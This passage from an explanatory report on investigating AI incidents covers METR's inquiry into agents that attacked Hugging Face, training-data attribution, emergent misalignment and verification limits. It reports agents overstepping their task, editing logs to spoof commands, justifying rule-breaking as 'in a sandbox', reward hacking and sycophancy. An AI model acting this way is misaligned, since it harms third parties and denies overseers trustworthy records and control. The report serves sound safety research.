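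| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI agents had to choose one main motive for each attacker, they chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 percent of attackers and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. But OpenAI first described it as an attempt to steal solutions, according to the summary in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

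Unlike the first account, METR's explanation fits the fact that the agents could already produce the flags and that many were confident their tasks had no legitimate solution. But it relies on what the agents wrote, and METR did not have time to check the labels in detail. The two leading motives are also hard to separate, because a record of someone else's attempt could contain both a solution and clues about the scoring.

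Investigators could test these explanations by restarting the agents shortly before they joined, telling some that Hugging Face held solutions but nothing about the scorer, telling others about the scorer but nothing about the solutions, and counting how many joined in each case. METR could not do this with the model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. METR had far more transcripts than Anthropic but could not run the kind of replay that had undermined Anthropic's first explanation.

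It is clearer that the agents knew the attack was not part of their task. METR found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was intended. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. The innocent explanation that Anthropic first gave for its own incidents hardly fits this evidence.

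### Investigating with unreliable records and assistants

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model.

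These assistants made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its assistants were lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

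The transcripts were not fully trustworthy either, because some agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". Larger changes would have been harder to detect. Investigators of capable agents may have to check that an agent has not edited its own log, which programmers normally assume of a faulty program.

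OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to what the agents did and how they reasoned. METR could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online post about the report, one reader objected to these limits and to the use of a model involved in the incident to analyse it. Another argued that the report was not truly independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people again. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

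Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation of its own incidents. METR will have at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from employees.

Outsiders without such access can sometimes still establish what happened. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode. But an edit history does not include an agent's reasoning, and outsiders cannot rerun an unreleased model to test a theory about its motives.

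A company may also fix a failure before explaining it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model the company was using internally for very long tasks. Its existing tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited use. It attributes the problem to the model's persistence, which gives the model more opportunities to do something unwanted. This description is useful for designing monitors, but it doesn't explain why the model persists in one situation and gives up in another.

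## Can a failure be traced back to training?

Saying that a model is too persistent, or that it explains away evidence, does not explain how it became that way. When a conventional program fails, engineers can usually find the change responsible by testing old versions, halving the range of possible changes with each test. For a language model, the changes that matter most happen in training, which uses documents, example answers and rewards for certain behaviour. Investigators can search the documents for matching text, estimate the effect of each example, or retrain the model without the suspect data.

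### Matching text

OLMoTrace, a search tool that Barez and colleagues describe, finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in its training data. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This lets the tool look up a phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, and search four trillion tokens in about 42 steps. It finds the longest match starting at each word of the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one.

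A match between an answer and a training document shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but not that it did. Suppose the assistant that recommended a dangerous dose had repeated a sentence from a veterinary website. Hundreds of other pages might give the same dose in different words, and the model might have recommended it without seeing that site. The documents that influenced the answer may also share none of its wording. Barez and colleagues point out that matching cannot explain how a model combined several sources, as it does in translation or reasoning.

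### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Let $\theta$ be the trained parameters, $L(z, \theta)$ the loss on a training example $z$, and $M$ the quantity to explain, such as the probability of the dangerous dose. Giving $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ during training would have changed the parameters slightly, to $\theta + \Delta$.

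Training ideally stops at a minimum, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. At the new minimum, the slope of the original average loss must therefore cancel the extra slope from $z$. Close to the old minimum, the slope of the average loss is approximately $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss. This gives

$$H\Delta + \varepsilon \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

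The influence of $z$ is the resulting change in $M$ per unit of extra weight:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta M(\theta)^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The term on the right, $\nabla_\theta L$, measures how strongly the example's loss depends on each parameter. The inverse Hessian converts this gradient into a change in the parameters, which is smaller in directions where moving them would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the training data. The term on the left, $\nabla_\theta M$, converts the parameter change into a change in the output. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ estimates the effect of deleting one of $n$ examples.

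Consider a toy model whose only parameter $\theta$ is its prediction, with training examples 1, 2 and 6 and the loss $(\theta - y)^2/2$ on an example $y$. Training settles on the average, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the example 6 is −3, so with $M = \theta$ the influence of that example is 3. Deleting it should therefore lower the prediction by 3/3 = 1, to 2. Retraining without it actually gives 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimate is wrong because it is accurate only for small changes and this one removes a third of the data, but with a million examples the difference would hardly matter.

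### What the approximation loses

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, which is about $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ entries for a 70-billion-parameter model. At two bytes each, they would take up roughly 10 billion terabytes, so the matrix is too large to store, let alone invert.

A common approximation, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and ignores interactions between parameters in different layers. Within a layer, it also assumes that the incoming activations are independent of the gradients flowing back from the output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this assumption reduces the number of entries from about 280 trillion to 34 million. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the resulting error. Methods that need less computation omit the Hessian and measure how closely the gradients of the training example and the output point in the same direction.

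Even an exact calculation would assume that the network had been trained all the way to a minimum, which developers rarely do with large networks. Without a minimum, the Hessian may have no usable inverse, so investigators usually replace it with a better-behaved matrix and add a small constant along the diagonal. According to Barez and colleagues, the result estimates how the parameters would respond to $z$ if they had to stay close to their present values and keep the model's other predictions much the same. It does not estimate what would have happened if the model had been trained without $z$, which is what an investigator usually wants to know.

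Scoring training examples one at a time also misses causes that can replace one another. If either of two copies of a document is enough to teach a model a mistake, deleting only one leaves the mistake in place, so both may get low scores. The same problem arose with the refund promise, where either of two passages in the prompt was enough to produce the promise.

### Checking the scores by retraining

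Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well these scores work when the responsible data is known. They removed every sentence in which their filters found a particular grammatical construction, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the original model got right. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction.

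In the model trained on the most data (5.6 billion tokens), the best method reached 86 percent for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where an ordinary keyword search reached 100 percent. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both names.

That last figure may not be as bad as it looks. In a model trained on Wikipedia, removing the sentences that linked the two names, along with many that mentioned only one of them, slightly lowered accuracy on well-covered facts, from 20.5 to 17.3 percent. The model evidently got many of its right answers some other way, so a high score for an indirectly related sentence could be correct. A 2025 result cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, on much larger models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, is similarly ambiguous. Documents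 supporting a fact were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. Without retraining, nobody can tell whether the scores were wrong or the researchers misjudged which documents were important.

Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A company in a dispute over harmful training data would have a reason to do so.

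### The cost of the counterfactual test

The most direct evidence comes from deleting the suspect data, retraining the model and seeing whether the failure goes away. For a 70-billion-parameter model and ten trillion tokens, one run takes about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, or 2.9 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second. Training is partly random, so a careful investigator would want several runs with the data and several without. Even the small-scale study *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) needed about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining.

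Researchers therefore run the test on smaller models or on large groups of documents. Barez and colleagues describe a project in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters. Removing documents related to biological weapons kept the models from learning what the researchers used as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. Each run took less than 1 percent of the computation in the 70-billion-parameter example. It is unclear whether filtering works as well, or is affordable, for the largest models.

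Deleting data can have side effects that make the result harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which removing some people's personal information made a model memorise more of what remained. They also cite work on subliminal learning, in which a model picked up another model's bias by training on number sequences that the other model had written, even though an investigator reading them would have found nothing suspicious.

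Fine-tuning uses far less data than the original training, so researchers can afford to repeat it many times. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave malicious or harmful answers to about 45 percent of unrelated test questions. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, using 12 runs for each condition:

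| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores clearly contain information about cause and effect, but removing the worst examples prevented only about a ninth of the bad answers. The examples that mattered most also differed between models, and scores worked best on the model that had produced them. An investigator who computes scores on a small model to save money may therefore blame the wrong documents for a failure in a large one.

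### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Strangely, training a model on bad career advice can make it malicious about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studies the company's model GPT-4o and offers an explanation that connects the training data to a pattern inside the network.

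Researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on thousands of answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct ones did not, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment. One copy was trained only on bad advice about car maintenance. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

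Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activity on 44 test questions had risen most during fine-tuning, then steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects, and they named the strongest the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies suppressed their misalignment.

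Their explanation is that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from its original training text. Making the model more like one of them raises the probability of all the wrong answers at once, so it is an easy way to reduce the training loss. But the model also picks up the character's other habits, which have nothing to do with cars.

Surprisingly little data was needed for the repair. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a copy trained on insecure code to 0.1 percent. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent, although the copy retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code at the end of retraining than the copy retrained on secure code. Neither repair required anyone to know about the toxic persona. The feature was more useful as a warning, because its activity rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, while the tests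 for misalignment still detected none. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

This is one of the best examples of tracing a failure to training, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the case was fairly easy. They already knew the misbehaviour and could produce it on demand, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They had also chosen the bad data themselves, so they didn't have to find it among trillions of tokens.

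Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to trace such features further back. They found similar ones in four open models, and steering with single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. That fits the explanation, but showing that the features depend on those stories would require retraining without them.

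### The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic

The best-known attempt outside the laboratory to trace a failure to training followed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. It first attributed the behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

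OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

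The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison fits the first part of the investigation, since going back to the previous version narrowed the cause down to one update. The usual next step, repeatedly halving the set of changes to find the faulty one, is much harder here. It works if a single change causes the fault, but if several changes cause it only in combination, each half may pass the test. Three changes can be combined into eight different versions, and ten into 1,024. A programmer can often build each version in minutes, but OpenAI would have had to repeat part of the model's training for each one.

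Halving also requires a test that distinguishes good versions from bad ones, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on its standard evaluations and a trial in which users seemed to like the update. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not describe a version trained without the thumbs-up reward. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy is much stronger than the evidence that any one part of it did.

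### The goblins

OpenAI had more success with a less serious problem. Its models had begun to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the reason.

The first clue was that ChatGPT mentioned goblins mostly to users who had chosen its "Nerdy" personality. These users received 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other users. The investigators then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

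That reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when the model wasn't using it. This may be partly because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples in later training, which could teach the habit again. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor although it never had that personality. The effects of the reward had probably passed into the data, so removing the reward alone would not have been enough, whereas deleting the faulty line usually fixes a conventional program. The account gives no results from a model trained without the reward and on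 filtered data, and such results would be the best test of the explanation.

This investigation had an advantage over most others because a computer can count mentions of goblins. Deciding whether a model has interpreted evidence too conveniently takes judgement, and the results depend on who or what is judging.

### Anthropic's search for the origin of biased reasoning

Anthropic faced that harder problem after Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems while insisting that they were simulated. It wanted to know where the model's biased reasoning had come from, so it looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards. A classifier searched for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then violated it. The most common excuse was that the tests would not check. The table gives the percentage of episodes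 that the classifier flagged early and late in this stage, with the largest falls first:

| Model | Early | Late | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 4.1 | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 3.4 | 2.0 | −1.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | −0.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |

If training had consistently rewarded this behaviour, the rates should have risen, but they did not. Anthropic concluded that its training tasks do not appear to encourage biased reasoning directly, and it found no single root cause.

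The flat rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they do not track the models' behaviour in tests. Anthropic ran its models through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and a grader scored each run from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's average score improved from about 4.4 to 1.7 during reinforcement learning, while its rate of flagged episodes hardly changed. If training can make the behaviour much rarer without affecting the flagged rate, it could presumably make it more common without affecting the rate too. The test scores are better evidence, and Mythos 5's average improved from about 5.2 midway through reinforcement learning to 4.1 at the end.

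Biased reasoning, at least as this test measures it, cannot be the only reason that Mythos 5 was so much more dangerous than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was among the models with the most biased reasoning, worse than Mythos 5. Yet it took severely harmful actions in only 21 percent of runs in the simulated hacking exercise, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5.

The search found one suggestive pattern. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. Most of these episodes came from computer tasks whose flaws made the intended solution unavailable. The surroundings were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suggests that training mostly in simulations may lead models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure.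 If so, the cause would be spread across a vast number of episodes in which the model was right about being in a simulation, and a search for bad reasoning would miss nearly all of them.

### The missing alignment environments

Anthropic came closest to finding a training change responsible for the failures when it compared two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early alignment environments, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle where only giving up earned a reward. Anthropic released the other version, which was trained without these environments, because employees found it more usable. The released version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

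Anthropic now considers this decision a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment. However, the released version was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. This penalty may have made the model more likely to continue when unsure, so comparing these two versions cannot isolate the effect of the environments.

A later experiment offers better evidence. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning, continued training it with more alignment environments, and compared the result with the released model. The average score for biased reasoning was 5.2 for the saved copy, 4.1 for the released model, and 2.8 for the model trained with the extra environments. The extra environments therefore appear to account for 1.3 points of the improvement, and ordinary training for the other 1.1.

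This result supports adding such environments, which Anthropic has done. It is weaker evidence of where the behaviour came from, because training can suppress a habit whatever its origin, just as training on correct health advice suppressed the effects of training on insecure code. The absence of these environments would count as a root cause if including them would have prevented the break-in, but the experiment measured reasoning in simulated scenarios, where a score of 2.8 still leaves some biased reasoning. A more direct test would replay the incident with the retrained copy, starting before Mythos 5 committed to its plan.

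Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking, or cheating to earn a higher reward, explains some of the differences between its models. It trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to cheat, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The variant carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight production models in the comparison did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that complex cheating increased during a training run behind the model mainly responsible for the real attack, and says that this may have contributed. Anthropic's experiment makes that more plausible, but only repeating OpenAI's training run without rewarding the cheating would show whether rewarding it led to the attack.

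## How far proofs and tests reach into large networks

If a proof ruled out a failure beforehand, nobody would have to trace it back through training. Engineers have such proofs for a few conventional programs, and a neural network is also a program, made of exactly specified arithmetic. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove properties of the network itself. The guaranteed-safety programme mostly checks the network's outputs instead.

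### What a proof about a network states

A network computes a function $f$. The verification problem is to decide whether the output has some property $\psi$ for every input $x$ in a chosen region $X$:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

A test checks the property for one input in the region, while a proof covers every input in it. A verifier can also disprove the property by finding a counterexample, an input in the region whose output lacks the property.

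*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property. For an image classifier, it might mean that the network still puts a given picture in the correct class whenever no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

Other properties describe physical situations. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks score each possible piece of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 whenever the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower.

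### Why exact answers can take so long

If the sign of each ReLU unit's input is known and stays the same throughout the region, the network is a linear function there and the problem is easy. Otherwise, a verifier may have to check both signs for each unit. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations.

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. They did so by building networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. It consists of a list of conditions such as "$p$ or $q$ or not $r$", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, that condition becomes

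$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - (p + q + (1 - r))\big)$$

If at least one part is true, the sum in the inner brackets is at least 1, so the ReLU gives 0 and $y$ is 1. If all three are false, $y$ is 0. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The network adds up $y$ over all $n$ conditions, so its output can reach $n$ only if some choice satisfies every condition. A verifier that always finished quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

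This is a worst-case result, like the one about finding the smallest circuit. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, puts off determining what each unit does and can often skip this step. Katz and colleagues used it to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

### Bounds that are quick but loose

For larger networks, verifiers start with bounds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number with a range and works out the ranges for the next layer. If a layer computes $y = Wx + b$ and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, then

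$$l_y = W^+ l + W^- u + b, \qquad u_y = W^+ u + W^- l + b$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. The resulting range contains every output the network can produce, and usually some that it can't. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why this is still useful: if the whole enlarged set has the property, the true outputs must have it as well. If the enlarged set doesn't have the property, the verifier can't tell whether the network is at fault or the bounds are too loose.

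Suppose a network has two identical units,

$$a = b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The difference $a - b$ is always 0. But interval propagation finds that $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1. It then subtracts as if they could vary independently and concludes that $a - b$ lies between −1 and 1. It could not prove even that the difference is always below 0.9.

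Better methods keep track of what the two numbers have in common. Zonotopes, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses, write each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, and the shared parts cancel on subtraction. Here, let $p = x_1 - x_2$. For $p$ between −1 and 1,

$$\frac{p}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(p) \;\le\; \frac{p}{2} + \frac{1}{2}$$

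Both units obey this, so when the verifier subtracts one from the other, $p/2$ cancels and $a - b$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is half as wide as before, but still not exact. To get the exact answer, the verifier has to split the problem by the sign of $p$. If $p$ is positive, both units equal $p$, and if it is negative, both equal 0, so the difference is 0 either way. This method is called branch and bound, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with every unit.

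Loose bounds get worse with depth, and current language models have dozens of layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced tighter bounds with interval bounds at some intermediate steps in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The final bounds changed by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 main sets of problems, up from 16 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by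 counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 3,108.

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties concerned small changes to its input values, from just one of them to all 150,528. The vision transformers were much smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their proposers had reduced the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible. GLM-5.1, a language model with 754 billion parameters, is about 5,500 times as large as VGG16 and nearly 10 million times as large as the bigger vision transformer.

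Parameter counts can make verification look more advanced than it is. A proof about a large network can be fairly easy if only one pixel of the input can change, because few units may then be able to switch between active and inactive. A language model has to accept any text that fits in its prompt, which is a far larger range of inputs.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers, which its author blames partly on a last-minute bug, and the winner had one. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that another program can check, though Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but networks run on rounded numbers, so an output very close to a boundary may fall on the other side in practice.

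### Proofs about parts of language models

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They examined whether the model's next token would stay the same if the numbers that encode the prompt changed slightly. In 45 of 50 cases, they certified that the top token would stay ahead of the 19 next most likely ones. They could certify this against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in only 20 cases.

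The changes were at most about 7 percent of the distance from one token to its nearest neighbour, so the certificates don't cover replacing even a single word. They also rely on a sampled estimate of one error, doubled for safety, which is weaker than a proof. Zhang and colleagues searched for a counterexample and found none.

The same method can test findings from interpretability. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 that detect repeated words. On 60 suitable prompts, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each head was guaranteed to keep attending most to the same word when the encoding changed slightly. One head passed on every prompt and the other on 1.7 percent of them. Someone who checked only the original prompts might have trusted both heads equally.

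Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked sparse autoencoders and transcoders in a similar way. Verifiers can't yet handle a whole language model, so the researchers worked one layer at a time, bounding how far the readable replacement could differ from the original component when someone rewords the prompt. In GPT-2, the possible difference was substantial at every layer and tended to grow towards the output. Loose bounds can't fully explain these results, because attacks also found large differences.

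When Ladner and Althoff retrained one sparse autoencoder to make it easier to verify, the bound on the difference fell by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proven to stay in the top 20 after rewording. Part of the reason may be GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next token 21 percent of the time. Either way, an explanation based on the features active in one failing prompt may not apply to the same request worded differently.

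A third project changes the model to make it easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced some attention heads in a GPT-2-sized model with short programs, then verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks. The result covers 1,280 specified prompts. The paper presents this as a way to check claims about circuits, not as verification of entire language models.

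### Randomised smoothing

Another approach treats the network as a black box, so it works at any size. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier $f$ many times on copies of the input with random noise added, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

If the most common answer has probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then $g$ gives the same answer for every input within a distance of

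$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the distance is about 1.16. This works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap so much that the classifier can't treat the two sets very differently. The probability has to be estimated from runs, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If 299 runs all give the same answer, $p$ is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence.

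For text, deleting words at random can take the place of Gaussian noise, which can't be added to a word. Suppose a model has to decide whether a 100-word request is harmful, and the verdict is the majority vote over many runs, each showing the model only 10 words chosen at random. If an attacker changes one word, it appears in 10 percent of runs, so the change can shift at most 10 percent of the votes and can't overturn a verdict that has more than 60 percent. If the attacker changes five words, at least one of them appears in about 42 percent of runs, so the verdict needs about 92 percent of the votes to be safe.

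The drawback is that a model given a tenth of a request will often misinterpret it. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed system, not the original model, and wrong answers can be just as stable as correct ones.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding a network can make proofs about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible lists, so a program can run a model on all of them and establish its exact accuracy. This would be impossible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts.

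Gross and colleagues worked out how the models do the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates. The order of the list hardly matters. A proof that uses some of this structure only needs to cover lists with at most three different numbers, with worst-case assumptions about everything else.

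| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third shows the difficulty, which is that each part of the network contains small irregularities the explanation leaves out, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most damaging way. In some of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy was practically zero, although the models were almost always right.

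*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A faithful explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof, which is a much harder test than plausibility. Two later groups have also used the method, but so far the evidence for it comes from toy models. Even a perfect result would only guarantee average performance, so it would not explain a particular failure or rule it out.

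### Nobody has specified harmless text

All these methods need a property that a program can check. Such a property is easy to write for the task of finding the maximum of four numbers. Nobody has written "truthful" or "harmless" as a checkable property of text, so a verifier cannot prove that a network's output is either, however fast the verifier becomes. Any definition would need a detailed model of the world, as a rule against harmful advice does.

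The closest attempt in the competition is a set of problems called safeNLP, which covers medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the points into two classes. The researchers reworded each relevant sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier assigns every point in the box to the right class.

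Such a classifier could be a useful filter, but the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording may fall outside the box, and most points inside it probably correspond to no sentence. The property also does not specify how a chatbot should answer the question once the filter has recognised it.

### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Companies therefore rely mainly on testing. Suppose a model handles 10,000 test requests without a failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the tests have not excluded with 95 percent confidence:

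$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

At 100 million uses a day, a rate of 0.03 percent would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about 300 million tests with no failures.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If an evaluator writes 100 scenarios and makes 100 small variations of each, and failures depend only on the scenario, the evaluator has effectively run 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3 percent. Some real users also try to cause failures, and they don't pick their prompts at random.

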